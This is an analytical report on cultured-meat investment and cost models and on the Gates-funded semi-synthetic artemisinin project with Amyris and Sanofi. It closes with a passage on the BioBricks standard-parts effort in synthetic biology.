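Researchers who observe events firsthand can correct how people in a field later remember them. People in cultured meat came to believe that participants at the 2011 Gothenburg meeting had agreed to drop the name "in vitro meat", but Stephens, who attended, saw several scientists hesitate or object. Fieldworkers also hear doubts that press releases leave out. Some early scientists were uncomfortable when journalists asked them for grand visions, because they knew how small their budgets were.

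However, some of the difference in confidence and style between the waves may come from where the researchers did their interviews. Stephens interviewed people between 2010 and 2013, while Sexton's interviews came later and centred on the San Francisco area. Stephens had begun a second set of interviews by 2019, which should allow a fairer comparison.

It is also difficult to infer why the field changed from what people did. Public funders rejected proposals before venture capital arrived, so investors probably filled a gap more than they pushed anyone out. But the fieldworkers did not observe those rejections, and they can't say whether a better proposal or another five years would have changed the outcome.

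They also cannot observe how the field would have developed without venture capital. University research grew alongside the start-ups, which counts against the idea that companies left university laboratories short of scientists. Without the start-ups, it might have grown faster because fewer trained scientists would have left for industry, or more slowly if the start-ups had persuaded governments that the idea was serious. The Netherlands comes closest to a test, because its government paid for research years before the investors came. Yet after the first Dutch project ended in 2009, Post still needed a billionaire to pay for his hamburger, and in 2016 he co-founded a company to develop it.

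## Cultured meat in investment figures and cost models

Investors put $989 million into cultured meat companies in 2021, about 300 times the $3.2 million that New Harvest gave in research grants over the seven years to April 2022. By 2024, annual investment had fallen by 94%, to $55 million.

These totals come from AgFunder, a venture capital firm that invests in food technology and owns the trade publication AgFunderNews. The publication's *Cultivated meat deep dive* gives the totals for the other years as $807 million for 2022, $177 million for 2023 and $82.6 million for 2025. About 85% of the five-year total came in the first two years, before US regulators allowed anyone to sell cultured meat.

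### Why the investment totals differ

GFI, which uses data from another firm, Net Zero Insights, reports $144 million for 2024 and $73.9 million for 2025. That is a fall of about half, whereas AgFunder's figures show investment rising by half. The two sources' figures for 2025 are close, so the opposite trends come mainly from their different figures for 2024.

So little money is coming in that a few deals can change the trend. AgFunderNews' *More grim news in cultivated meat sector as Meatable folds*, from December 2025, reports that AgFunder's 2024 total leaves out an undisclosed sum raised by Hoxton Farms, and puts the 2025 total at $65 million. The later figure is $17.6 million higher, exactly the size of the round Mosa Meat raised that month. The firms may also classify companies differently, and GFI warns that it revises its own figures. Neither series is good evidence of a recovery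 or a further decline, but both put 2025 investment at less than a tenth of AgFunder's 2021 peak.

### How to estimate what the meat would cost

A techno-economic analysis estimates the unit cost of a product made in a hypothetical factory. An engineer decides how much the factory will produce, prices the machines, ingredients and labour, and divides the yearly cost by the yearly output.

The cost of cultured meat depends heavily on the growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells. It contains sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and small amounts of growth factors, which are proteins that prompt cells to divide. Cost also depends on cell density, the weight of cells in each litre at harvest. A denser culture needs fewer tanks, but the cells' waste, mainly ammonia and carbon dioxide, eventually stops them growing.

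Large tanks, or bioreactors, cost less per litre than small ones. But animal cells have no rigid wall, so the stirring and bubbling needed to supply oxygen and remove carbon dioxide can kill them. The tanks must also stay sterile, because bacteria grow much faster than animal cells and can take over a batch. The price of each kilogram of meat must also cover part of the cost of building the factory and a return for its investors.

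In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, process engineer David Humbird modelled a factory with 24 tanks of 20,000 litres each. He assumed that operators would fill each tank to 80% and harvest 110 grams of cells per litre, so each tank would yield 1,760 kg per batch (16,000 litres × 0.11 kg per litre). Reaching that density requires cells that produce less waste than ordinary ones. In his simulation, ordinary cells stopped growing at 7 grams per litre, which would yield only 112 kg per tank.

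The factory makes 6.8 million kg a year. Its equipment and buildings cost $178 million, and engineering, construction and a reserve for surprises bring the investment to $328 million. The capital cost of each kilogram then works out as follows:

- Repaying the investment at about 15% a year costs $49 million.
- Maintenance and insurance, at 9% a year, cost $30 million.
- The total of $79 million, divided by 6.8 million kg, is about $12 per kilogram.

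Repaying the investment accounts for about $7 of the $12 per kilogram, though Humbird's text attributes all $12 to it. Nutrients add $22, and filters, power and labour another $3, for a total of $37.

### Two cost models and why they disagree

Humbird judged that bulk cells would have to cost no more than about $25 per kilogram for people to buy the product even occasionally, because processing and distribution would roughly double the price. His $37 design exceeded that limit. A second design, which continually washes waste out of the tank, reached 195 grams of cells per litre, but it needed small tanks and expensive filters and cost $51 per kilogram. Using tanks larger than 50,000 litres didn't help either, because trapped carbon dioxide lowered the cell density enough to outweigh the savings.

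Humbird did find one way to get below $25. The first design would cost $22 if soybean protein broken down by enzymes could replace most of the purified amino acids. But nobody made a soybean product that could do this, and he called its price and suitability somewhat speculative.

*TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021), a study for GFI by the Dutch environmental consultancy CE Delft, reached much lower figures. It used confidential data from more than sixteen companies and research institutes, and put the cost at $150 to more than $22,000 per kilogram at the prices of the time. The range was so wide mainly because companies disagreed about how much albumin, an expensive protein, their cells needed.

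They then reduced the cost in steps for a factory running in about 2030. They first assumed that growth factors would become a thousand times cheaper and that companies would use a fifth as much of the other costly proteins, at a hundredth of the price, which brought the cost to about $18. Assuming that investors would wait 30 years to get their money back, instead of four, lowered it to $8. Assuming faster production and larger cells lowered it to $6.43.

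| | Humbird | Vergeer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 6,800 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Investment | $328 million | $450 million |
| Cells per litre | 110 g in the cheaper design | About 180 g (calculated from cell number and size) |
| Hygiene | Clean rooms | Food-industry standard, no clean rooms |
| Yearly repayment, as a share of investment | 15% | 25% over four years, or 3.3% over 30 |
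| Cost per kilogram | $37 or $51 | $17.72, falling to $6.43 |

Factories cost almost the same in the two studies, at $48 of investment per kilogram of yearly output for Humbird and $45 for CE Delft. Most of the difference in total cost comes from the nutrients. Clean rooms explain little of it, since all of Humbird's buildings add only about $3 per kilogram. Humbird estimated nutrient prices from how much of each ingredient the industry would buy, while CE Delft relied partly on industry sources who expected protein prices to collapse. After those price cuts, everything except capital costs less than $7 per kilogram in the CE Delft model, compared with $22 for nutrients alone in Humbird's.

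The drop from $18 to $8 comes from giving investors longer to recover their money, not from any change in the biology. Recovering $450 million over four years adds about $11 to each kilogram, compared with $1.50 over 30 years. But under the 30-year plan, investors would only get their money back, with no profit. With CE Delft's other improvements but the original four-year terms, the cost was $13.40, while conventional meat cost about $2 to produce. Vergeer and colleagues said openly that investors would have to accept much lower returns than usual, and suggested subsidies or charitable money. The lowest figure therefore depended on funders quite unlike the venture capitalists GFI was courting.

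The study's first version was even more optimistic, with a possible cost of $5.66 per kilogram, according to Just Food's *cell based meat could be cost competitive by 2030*. In November 2021 the consultants withdrew a scenario because it combined very dense cultures with very large cells, which was "physically impossible" under their own assumptions. At the highest density and cell size they mention in their correction, the cells would fill the tank and leave no room for liquid.

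### What the cost evidence shows in 2025 and 2026

Both models are now five years old, and companies say they have cut costs a great deal since. *Meating the moment*, an article from June 2025, put the cost of cultured meat in the tens of dollars per pound, with lower projections for production at scale. The more specific claims in the table come from companies or people who work for them, and outsiders can't check most of these claims.

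| Company | Claim | Per kilogram | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourmey | $3.43 per pound | $7.56 | A projection that needs medium at about 20 cents a litre |
| Believer Meats | $6.20 per pound | $13.67 | A blend of chicken cells and plants, made at scale |
| Aleph Farms | $6.45 per pound | $14.22 | Projected production cost of beef in 5,000-litre tanks |
| Mosa Meat | About €8 per pound | About €18 | Worked out from the company's claim of a 100,000-fold cost cut |
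| Wildtype | Under $10 per pound | Under $22 | Inputs for salmon only |

The first figure comes from a 2026 review, *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat*, and the last two come from Friedrich. Aleph Farms told AgFunderNews that its estimate came from an independent analysis. If all the claims are true, the leading companies have roughly reached the cost that CE Delft thought possible on commercial terms. That is still several times the cost of ordinary chicken, which the investor Steven Finn put at "a dollar for a pound on a good day".

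The cost of growth medium is probably the most outdated part of Humbird's model. The pet-food company Meatly says it has reduced this cost to $0.30 a litre. If a medium at that price could support 110 grams of cells per litre, nutrients would cost about $2.70 per kilogram instead of $22, and Humbird's total would drop from $37 to about $18. Tanks, buildings, power and labour would make up most of the remaining cost.

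Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed* says Humbird's main conclusion was that culture medium could never cost less than $1 a litre. Humbird's journal article doesn't depend on that limit. Its soybean case implies nutrients at about 66 cents a litre, and Humbird still thought cheap medium would not be enough.

A price per litre also means little unless we know how many cells a litre can feed. In *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing*, Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues (2026) modelled a 20,000-litre tank that yields about 2,000 kg of cells per batch. Their medium contains about 9 grams of sugar, amino acids and protein per litre, but they assumed a litre could grow 105 grams of cells, including about 30 grams of dry matter, so a real medium would have to be several times richer. The cell density is also an assumption, and they say that reaching it needs advances in growing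 animal cells at industrial scale. They found that growing the cells, sterilising the medium, cleaning the tanks and cooling were all major obstacles.

Reviewers still disagree about cultured meat's prospects. *Scaling Cultured Meat*, a 2025 review, called large-scale production uncertain because projections depend heavily on unverified assumptions. Food Manufacture's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) reported a more hopeful view, that costs below €10 per kilogram could bring rough price parity. The accounts of a full-sized factory making cultured meat at a profit would be much better evidence than another model, but nobody has published any yet.

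### What companies promised and what they delivered

Eat Just, formerly JUST, missed its promised launch date of 2018. In December 2020 Singapore became the first country to approve a cultured meat when it allowed the sale of the company's chicken, under the name GOOD Meat. The company began building a $46 million factory there in June 2022 and planned to open it in early 2023.

The factory never opened, and Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that a court officer seized its unused equipment and plans to auction it on 15 December 2026. In 2022 the company had also announced a much larger plant with 250,000-litre tanks, five times the best size in Humbird's model. Its chief executive, Josh Tetrick, said at the time that success was not certain but highly probable. By 2025 he had concluded that plants costing hundreds of millions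 of dollars could not be profitable, and the company now says it has moved away entirely from the production methods it had been using.

Upside Foods paused its plan for a large factory in Glenview, Illinois, and chose to expand a smaller one in California. It later bid $50 million for Believer Meats' factory in North Carolina. Believer had finished the factory, which could make 12,000 tonnes of chicken a year, and had won US approval. The company closed in December 2025 without giving a public reason. AgFunderNews had reported that the firm that designed and built the factory was suing for $34 million in unpaid bills.

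The Dutch company Meatable closed the same month. It had raised more than $105 million but had no approval to sell its pork anywhere, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat's casualties*. Three other companies in that round-up, CellRev, Upstream Foods and SCiFi Foods, also shut down because they could not raise enough money.

Some companies did produce cultured meat. Vow grew quail cells in a 20,000-litre tank in Sydney, close to the largest size drug companies use. Wildtype won US approval for its salmon in 2025 and sells it to restaurants, though its founder Justin Kolbeck compares the scale to a microbrewery's, with most of the work done by hand. Finn, who invests in cultured seafood, told AgFunderNews that approvals no longer persuade investors and that companies now have to show real sales.

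### Why the money left

Jeff Tripician, who ran Meatable for about a year from mid-2024, blames overpromising first. In Food Ingredients First's *Cultivated meat is broken*, he says that scientists who led start-ups told investors what they thought investors wanted to hear. Private equity funds usually expect a return within five to seven years, and he thinks the technology needed at least a decade. Tripician has since returned to the conventional meat industry and has an interest in explaining why his company failed. Tetrick, an entrepreneur, also made promises, so the problem wasn't limited to scientists. But the missed dates and unopened factories support Tripician's account.

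He also blames politicians, but the bans on cultured meat came too late to have started the collapse in investment. AgFunder's total fell by 78% between 2022 and 2023, while Italy passed its ban in late 2023 and Florida became the first US state to do so in May 2024. Seven US states, Italy and Hungary have banned cultured meat, and Tripician confirms that livestock farmers lobbied hard against it. The bans may have discouraged investors from coming back. Slow regulators did more direct harm. Meatable was seeking approval in five places at about $2 million each, and some regulators made it start again. The fees were only about a tenth of what it had raised, but the delays also meant paying 86 scientists for longer while it had no product to sell.

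Rising interest rates fit the timing better. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made safe investments more attractive than start-ups that might never earn a profit. Higher rates would also make factories more expensive, but raising the interest rate in Humbird's model from 7.5% to 12.5% over ten years would add only about $1.70 to his $37 cost estimate. The best test would be to compare cultured meat with other young food companies, because rising rates should have hurt them all. Finn suggests another reason for the timing. Around 2018, investors expected start-ups to sell cells as an ingredient for plant-based meat, but that market did not grow as they had hoped.

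Biology probably explains why companies missed their dates. Humbird had described the limits on cell density and tank size before GOOD Meat announced its giant tanks. But GOOD Meat cancelled the tanks before building them, so the cancellation doesn't prove him right, and Vow's plant shows that a 20,000-litre tank can work for at least one kind of cell. Elliot Swartz, a scientist at GFI, says some companies overhyped their claims but critics also overhyped the case against them.

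The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Low interest rates let companies promise dates they were very unlikely to meet, given the biology. Investors left when rates rose and the dates passed, and bans and slow approvals then gave them less reason to return.

### How nonprofits recovered what companies had learned

SCiFi Foods, a Californian start-up, had spent four years and tens of millions of dollars developing cow cells for a burger. When it closed in June 2024, its assets went up for auction to repay creditors. The Good Food Institute (GFI) won the bidding for eight cell lines and the recipes for their growth medium in late August. The cells went to Tufts University in September, and GFI announced the purchase on 16 October 2025 in *Cultivated meat cell lines freed up for use by entire sector*.

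The most useful of these cells divide indefinitely, so researchers don't have to take more from a cow. They also float in liquid instead of clinging to a surface, which makes them much easier to grow in large tanks. The Tufts University Center for Cellular Agriculture's *Open Cell Bank* plans to offer three cell lines first. Researchers join a waiting list that serves academics before companies, but anyone can already read the recipes for the growth medium.

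GFI estimates that developing such cells costs each start-up between $2 million and $10 million. A new company would probably save less than that by using them, because the cells are only a starting point, as Andrew Stout of Tufts says in AgFunderNews' *Open-source moment for cultivated meat as GFI releases SCiFi Foods' cell lines*. The cells could also improve cost models, since Humbird had to rely largely on data from hamster cells that drug companies use. Swartz says most recipes for cultured meat medium are trade secrets.

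New Harvest is trying a cheaper way to recover data from companies that are closing. Under its Knowledge Stewardship Agreement, people closing a company donate its data, which New Harvest stores, sorts with partners and makes public. Daan Luining, a co-founder of Meatable, signed the first agreement in July 2026, according to New Harvest's *The Knowledge Stewardship Initiative* (2026). The nonprofit has paid for the work from general donations and is still looking for dedicated funding. One agreement is not enough to tell how much useful data New Harvest will recover, and creditors may claim anything valuable before a founder can donate it.

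These rescues support Datar's complaint that companies worked in isolation, but the cause seems to have been secrecy more than refused licences.

### Whether the goals of sparing animals and open science survived

The goal of sparing animals passes the first check easily, since New Harvest promised a "more humane food source" in its founding sentence. It is harder to judge how much of the money still serves that goal. Investors put most of their money into companies that grow meat, but some of the survivors have turned to luxury products or other businesses. BlueNalu is starting with bluefin tuna, and Upside has opened a division that sells growth medium to laboratories. In FoodNavigator's *Cellular ag moves beyond the startup phase*, Friedrich says governments fund the science for food security, not for the climate or biodiversity. Cheap cultured meat would spare animals whatever its funders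 wanted, but a government concerned with food supply could just as well support more chicken farms.

GFI still works toward the goal, but almost nobody has achieved it. Upside's full capacity of a million pounds a year would replace at most 200,000 chickens annually, assuming about five pounds of meat per bird. The real number would be lower, because the product contains plant protein and some diners would otherwise have eaten something other than chicken.

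Open science was less clearly a founding goal. New Harvest did not call for public results in its 2004 sentence, and openness became a priority only later. Grants from New Harvest and GFI total about $16 million, roughly 0.5% of the $3.4 billion that GFI counts as investment since 2016. Some of GFI's grants went to plant-based food.

That share understates public and charitable research, and now that the boom is over, university research no longer looks tiny beside private investment. David Kaplan of Tufts says the Bezos Earth Fund has committed about $100 million over two years to three university centres. AgFunder's total for investment in all cultured meat companies in 2024 and 2025 was $138 million. The centres may not spend all their money on cultured meat, though, or publish everything they find.

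New Harvest, GFI and Tufts still work to make knowledge public, and have partly succeeded. Researchers can now read recipes for culture medium that used to be secret and request cells that one company spent years developing, but most of what the other companies learned remains private.

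## Synthetic biology in one project: the malaria drug and the company that made it

In December 2004, the Gates Foundation gave $42.6 million for the malaria project to the Institute for OneWorld Health, a San Francisco nonprofit. A course of treatment cost $2.40, and the foundation wanted to cut that to "well under a dollar" (Peplow, 2016, *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance*). The scientists got microbes to produce a new ingredient for the drug, and in 2014 the French drug company Sanofi began selling treatments made with it. In 2015, however, Sanofi made none of the new ingredient.

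### A medicine that depended on the harvest

By the early 2000s, malaria parasites in much of the world could survive older, cheaper drugs such as chloroquine. In 2002 the World Health Organization recommended artemisinin combination therapies (ACTs) instead. These pair a drug derived from artemisinin with a second drug, so that parasites resistant to one will probably die from the other. Artemisinin came only from sweet wormwood, a herb grown mainly in China and Vietnam.

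The project's partners described the supply problem in *Microbially Derived Artemisinin* (2007). A hectare of wormwood yields about 5 kg of artemisinin, 12 to 18 months after planting. The partners estimated that 100 million adult treatments would take 17,000 hectares, but in 2004 farmers were growing only about 4,700. Those figures imply about 0.85 grams of artemisinin per adult treatment, which alone cost between $0.77 and $1.36 at the 2006 price of $900 to $1,600 per kilogram.

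The long wait for a harvest also made the price unstable. High prices drew farmers to the crop until too much artemisinin reached the market. Prices then fell, and many growers switched to more dependable crops. Paddon and Keasling (2014), in *Semi-synthetic artemisinin*, put the price at over $600 per kilogram in early 2012 and under $300 in late 2013. Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, led the research behind the project.

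### What each partner gave up and kept

OneWorld Health kept $22.6 million of the grant to deal with regulators and plan how the drug would reach poor countries. Keasling's laboratory got $8 million for basic research. The other $12 million went to Amyris, a start-up that Keasling and other Berkeley scientists had founded in 2003, to develop an industrial process. "Not a bad seed round for a start-up," Jack Newman, one of the founders, told BioWorld that December. The founders gave up no shares for the money, and Newman wanted the project well under way before they looked for more funding.

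The partners divided the rights by product and by market, according to a 2007 case study in the *Handbook of Best Practices*, a guide to managing patents in health and agriculture. For malaria treatments in developing countries, Berkeley charged no royalties to OneWorld Health or Amyris. Amyris also had to license the inventions it made in the project to OneWorld Health for free. In return, Amyris could use the technology for malaria drugs in rich countries and for other products anywhere, and would pay Berkeley royalties on those sales.

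This bargain gave Amyris a reason to work on a drug that would earn it very little. But a royalty-free licence only removes the fee for using the technology. It doesn't make fermentation cheaper or oblige anyone to manufacture the drug.

### How the yeast reached 25 grams per litre

Wormwood cells build amorphadiene, a molecule with 15 carbon atoms, and then add oxygen to it in several steps to make artemisinin. The researchers wanted microbes to make artemisinic acid, which forms late in this process. Chemists would then convert the acid into artemisinin, which is why the product is called semi-synthetic artemisinin.

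Keasling's laboratory started with the bacterium *E. coli*. With added genes from yeast and a synthetic version of a wormwood gene, it made 112 milligrams of amorphadiene per litre. The researchers estimated that an affordable drug would require 25 grams per litre, over 200 times as much. Better enzymes and a new feeding method raised the yield to that level, but the bacteria were bad at adding oxygen to amorphadiene to make artemisinic acid. They made more than a gram of the acid per litre only at 20°C, which is too cold for an industrial tank.

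The team chose baker's yeast, which could add the oxygen but made only 150 milligrams of amorphadiene per litre. A different strain raised amorphadiene to 40 grams per litre, but it made only a tenth as much artemisinic acid, and many of the cells died. The wormwood enzyme that adds oxygen gets its electrons from a partner enzyme, and too much of the partner seems to have produced harmful forms of oxygen. When the researchers reduced the partner enzyme and added three more wormwood genes, the yeast made 25 grams of artemisinic acid per litre. They also stopped using galactose, a sugar that costs about a hundred times as much as glucose.

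Amyris had finished this work by 2008. The team published the genes in *Nature* in April 2013, as Sanofi launched large-scale production, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

The 25 grams came from a two-litre laboratory vessel. Kung, Lund and colleagues (2018), in *Approaches and Recent Developments for the Commercial Production of Semi-synthetic Artemisinin*, explain that the yeast fed on pure ethanol, which requires more oxygen than a large tank can supply. A mixture of ethanol and glucose might work in a factory, but it cuts amorphadiene to less than 20 grams per litre. All five authors worked at Amyris and held its shares or options, so they had little reason to understate the result.

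### Why Sanofi stopped

In 2008 Amyris licensed the yeast to OneWorld Health, which sublicensed it to Sanofi, according to Amyris's annual report for 2013. The partners hoped to start selling the product in 2010, according to KFF Health News' *Sanofi-Aventis, OneWorld, Amyris Partner To Develop Artemisinin To Treat Malaria*.

The chemistry for turning artemisinic acid into artemisinin took longer than that. Amyris had avoided light-driven reactions because it expected large reactors for them to be expensive. Its own method converted about 40% of the acid. Sanofi's chemists improved on this slightly, concluded that the method would never be cheap enough, and went back to light-driven reactions. Their reactor converted about 55%.

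PATH (2013), the global health nonprofit that had by then absorbed OneWorld Health, announced that Sanofi would make 35 tons of artemisinin in 2013 and 50 to 60 tons a year by 2014. Sanofi promised to work on a "no-profit, no-loss" basis, so it would charge what the artemisinin cost to make, about $350 to $400 per kilogram. The promise did not cap the price or commit Sanofi to subsidise the drug if farmers could sell it for less.

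By February 2016, artemisinin from farmed plants had sold for under $250 per kilogram for two years, about $100 to $150 less than the factory-made version. An adult treatment uses 0.85 grams, so the difference was only about 9 to 13 cents per patient. But on 60 tonnes a year it came to between $6 million and $9 million, and nobody had agreed to pay that to keep the factory busy.

Prashant Yadav, who studied the market at the University of Michigan, gave Peplow other reasons. Drug makers such as Guilin Pharma in China and Cipla in India didn't want to buy a key ingredient from a competitor. Demand had also levelled off, partly because better tests meant that fewer people without malaria were taking malaria drugs. Sanofi had used its artemisinin in 39 million of its own treatments, about 10% of world demand, and had sold none to other manufacturers.

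Sanofi then agreed to sell its factory in Garessio, Italy, to Huvepharma, the Bulgarian company that had been fermenting the yeast. Huvepharma planned to restart production later in 2016. It hoped to sell more widely because it made no malaria treatments of its own, but it would switch to plant artemisinin if it couldn't cut its costs.

### Whether the project made treatment cheaper or steadier

Treatment did get cheaper, but before the yeast could have contributed much. The median price of Sanofi's ACT was $0.92 per adult treatment by 2012, and it changed little after the company switched to semi-synthetic artemisinin. The handbook gives a more ambitious target of cutting the cost of the drugs tenfold, to about 24 cents a course. That was probably never realistic, because even at $250 per kilogram, the artemisinin in an adult treatment costs about 21 cents, excluding the second drug and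 the cost of making the tablets.

By 2016 PATH and Keasling were describing the project's aim differently, telling Peplow that semi-synthetic artemisinin was always meant to supplement the plant supply. Claire Marris, a sociologist then at King's College London, had argued in 2013 that project leaders added this aim later and that the basic premise had been a cheaper product. The partners' 2007 article partly supports both accounts. In it they expected farmers to remain important and wanted an additional, reliable source, but called lower cost the "ultimate goal". Keasling also seems to have wanted more than a supplement. The ETC Group's *Artemisinin & Synthetic Biology* (2014), a study by campaigners worried about farmers' livelihoods, reported that he had publicly stated that he aimed to replace the plant source entirely, and he told Peplow he hoped the yeast would one day dominate.

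The evidence that the yeast steadied prices is weak. PATH said prices had been more stable and supply adequate since semi-synthetic artemisinin entered the market. Yadav thought the semi-synthetic version had "contributed somewhat" but gave more credit to steady demand and long-term purchasing contracts set up by the Global Fund, which buys malaria drugs for poor countries. Much of the fall in price from over $600 may also have come before Sanofi's output reached patients in 2014.

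The yeast could have helped hold down artemisinin prices even while the tanks stood empty. If buyers know that a factory can make artemisinin for $400 per kilogram, growers and traders may find it harder to charge $600. But Sanofi could supply only about a third of the world's needs, and only if someone kept the factory ready. Nobody can test this effect without a bad harvest.

It is unclear how much semi-synthetic artemisinin manufacturers make today. Kung and colleagues wrote in 2018 that manufacturers were using Sanofi's process to make "up to" 60 tonnes a year, which sounds more like capacity than output. *From Plant to Yeast* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, October 2022) still described wormwood as the main source of artemisinin.

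### What Amyris did with the rest of the technology

Amyris needed to change very little to make other products. Farnesene, a raw material for fuels and cosmetics, has 15 carbon atoms, as amorphadiene does, and yeast makes both from the same precursor. Replacing one enzyme makes an amorphadiene strain produce farnesene instead.

Amyris went public in 2010, hoping mainly to sell fuel. In February 2012 it withdrew the farnesene production targets it had given investors, before its own factory at Brotas in Brazil started up. Slides published by the Department of Energy (2016) list buses in São Paulo and a first jet flight among the uses of its fuel. But fuel has to compete with oil on price, and the company increasingly turned to products that sell for more. According to Amyris' *About us*, it had completed large-scale production of squalane, an oil used in moisturisers, by 2011 and added a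 sweetener in 2018.

Amyris then began selling cosmetics directly to shoppers under brands such as Biossance and JVN Hair. AgFunderNews' *Amyris CEO on the post-bankruptcy re-boot* reports that these brands lost a lot of money, while making ingredients for other companies brought poor margins. In February 2023 Amyris sold squalane and two other cosmetic ingredients to the fragrance company Givaudan for $200 million, according to Renewable Carbon. Amyris filed for bankruptcy that August with about $1.15 billion of debt. JVN Hair sold for $1.25 million, according to Green Chemicals Blog's *Amyris rebuilds Post-Bankruptcy*.

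In May 2024 Amyris emerged as a private company owned by lenders tied to Foris Ventures, the firm of longtime backer John Doerr. Its chief executive, Kathy Fortmann, says the company used about as much cash in all of 2025 as it once used in a month, but it is not yet profitable. She would develop a biofuel for a customer but never make it in Amyris's main factory, because she thinks that would be "wasting the crown jewels". In November 2026 Amyris (2026) announced that it would buy Oobli, which makes sweet-tasting proteins.

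### The foundation's second deal

In April 2016 the Gates Foundation went back to Amyris and bought $5 million of its shares as a charitable investment. In a letter agreement that Amyris (2016) filed with the US financial regulator, the company promised to spend at least that much on developing yeast that could make malaria drugs more cheaply. The foundation cited the volatile plant supply as one reason for investing, so it evidently did not think the first project had solved that problem.

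The new terms covered several things that royalty-free licences could not:

- From 2017 Amyris had to fill reasonable orders for up to 300 tonnes a year of artemisinic acid and amorphadiene combined.
- It could charge drug manufacturers no more than its production cost plus 10%.
- It had to leave its current yeast and production instructions with an independent third party and update them twice a year.
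- The foundation could pass the yeast to other manufacturers, under a permanent licence that cost it $10,000.

The third-party deposit protected the foundation in case Amyris lost interest or failed. If the arrangement outlived the bankruptcy, another company could still make the drug. The shares were a worse idea, since ownership of Amyris passed to its lenders and the foundation's stake probably became worthless. Amyris also had a duty to fill orders, but drug makers had no reason to place any as long as farmers could sell artemisinin for less.

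### Whether charity paid for somebody else's products

On the kinder reading, the contract protected the project's goal. Amyris delivered the yeast, nobody collected royalties on drugs for poor countries, and Sanofi promised to sell at cost. The product then proved unnecessary because a good harvest gave patients cheap treatment made from plants. The foundation had spent $64 million in all, by Peplow's count, which could still be justified as insurance against a bad harvest. But that insurance was useful only if the yeast process remained available when harvests failed, and by 2016 Sanofi was selling the factory to a company prepared to go back to using plants.

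Marris was more suspicious. She had sat through many talks in which scientists showed slides of African children and mosquitoes and used the project to win support for synthetic biology as a whole. Some of the field's first actual products were cosmetics, and she asked why people didn't hear more about those. Amyris's finances also support her suspicion. Charity had paid to develop the company's technology before it sought other investors, and most of what it later sold had nothing to do with malaria.

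It is harder to show that the drug suffered as a result. Amyris had finished the yeast two years before it went public, and Sanofi was responsible for production after that. Amyris had also received the rights to other products in exchange for accepting so little from the drug. Its commercial work could even have helped malaria patients. Amyris's farnesene yeast produced over 100 grams per litre on ordinary sugar, and Kung and colleagues expected that swapping one enzyme would make it a much better source of amorphadiene. In 2018 they still described this as a prospect, though a company may have done it without publishing.

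The technology didn't make its investors rich either. When the company went bankrupt, its debts were about 18 times the total the foundation had spent on the malaria project. The charitable grant led to moisturisers and sweeteners for other people, but the evidence doesn't show that malaria patients lost a drug they would otherwise have had.

This project shows that a donor and a start-up can divide rights this way and still deliver the technology, but one case can't show how often the arrangement works, especially one that people retell so often because the science succeeded. Sanofi's pricing promise also went largely untested, because plant artemisinin was so cheap that Sanofi had little chance to profit from its own. Another year like 2012 would have tested the promise properly, because Sanofi could have charged at least 50% more than its costs.

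## Synthetic biology in licences, safety rules and company filings

The malaria project used synthetic biology to make one drug. A group of engineers at MIT had a broader plan to give biologists a stock of standard genetic parts that anyone could use. Some of the same people soon promised to help keep dangerous DNA from anyone who might misuse it. Openness and safety both became public goals of the field, with quite different results.

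### Standard parts and who paid for them

Computer engineers build circuits from components that other people have made and tested. Genetic engineers had nothing similar, and often had to work out a new method each time they joined two pieces of DNA. In *Idempotent Vector Design for Standard Assembly of Biobricks* (2003), Tom Knight, a computer engineer at MIT, proposed a standard that would "remove much of the tedium and surprise". Every part, or BioBrick, has the same short sequences at its ends, where enzymes can cut it. Joining two parts produces a longer part with those same ends, so an engineer can attach a third in the same way.

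The first batch of BioBrick components was sent out before the paper was published. *DARPA BioComp Plasmid Distribution 1.00 of Standard Biobrick Components* (Knight, 2002) lists twelve pieces of dried DNA and gives storage instructions. As the title suggests, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the sponsor.

Knight, the bioengineer Drew Endy and their colleagues then set up a shared registry of parts at MIT. In 2004 they began a student competition, now called iGEM, which trained newcomers to the field. Teams receive a kit of parts, spend a summer building an organism and add their new parts to the registry. Endy also co-founded the BioBricks Foundation, a nonprofit. The ERC Association's *Agreement to Share Bioengineering Resources Accelerates Research* gives the foundation's mission as ensuring that people engineer biology "in an open and ethical manner to benefit all people and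 the planet".

The founders saw openness as compatible with commerce. The *BioBrick Public Agreement Plasmid Collection*, a catalogue from Addgene, a nonprofit that stores and ships DNA, presents shared parts as a way to get products to market sooner. Knight also made a security argument. In a briefing for critics of the field, the ETC Group quoted him telling *New Scientist* in 2006 that people can either keep a dangerous technology secret or develop it faster and better than everyone else, and that only the second was realistic. Drexler had defended research on molecular manufacturing in much the same way.

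Government paid for most of the field's growth in the United States. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding* put federal spending at about $820 million from 2008 to 2014. DARPA's spending rose from almost nothing in 2010 to more than $100 million in 2014, over three times the NSF's spending that year. JD Supra attributes nearly 60% of the $820 million to DARPA. That would be about $490 million, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, so the percentage may describe 2014 alone. JD Supra puts the NSF's spending since 2008 at $138 million. The NSF's main project was SynBERC, a Berkeley-based research centre that it planned to stop funding in 2016.

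Nonprofits gave far less than the federal government. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent nearly $10 million on the field's risks, ethics and regulation between 2005 and 2014. Together with the $64 million that the Gates Foundation spent on the malaria drug, this is about 9% of the federal total, although the periods differ. Engineers rather than donors started the parts programme, using military money, and then created a nonprofit to keep the results open.

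### How well the parts worked

A shared part is of little use if it doesn't work for other people. In a 2010 *Nature* article, *Five hard truths for synthetic biology*, the journalist Roberta Kwok reported that many parts in the registry were poorly described, partly because students had made them in a hurry. Randy Rettberg, who ran the registry, told Kwok that other users had confirmed about 1,500 parts as working and reported about 50 failures. That is a good record for the parts people had tried, but the registry held thousands more, and some users may not have bothered to report failures.

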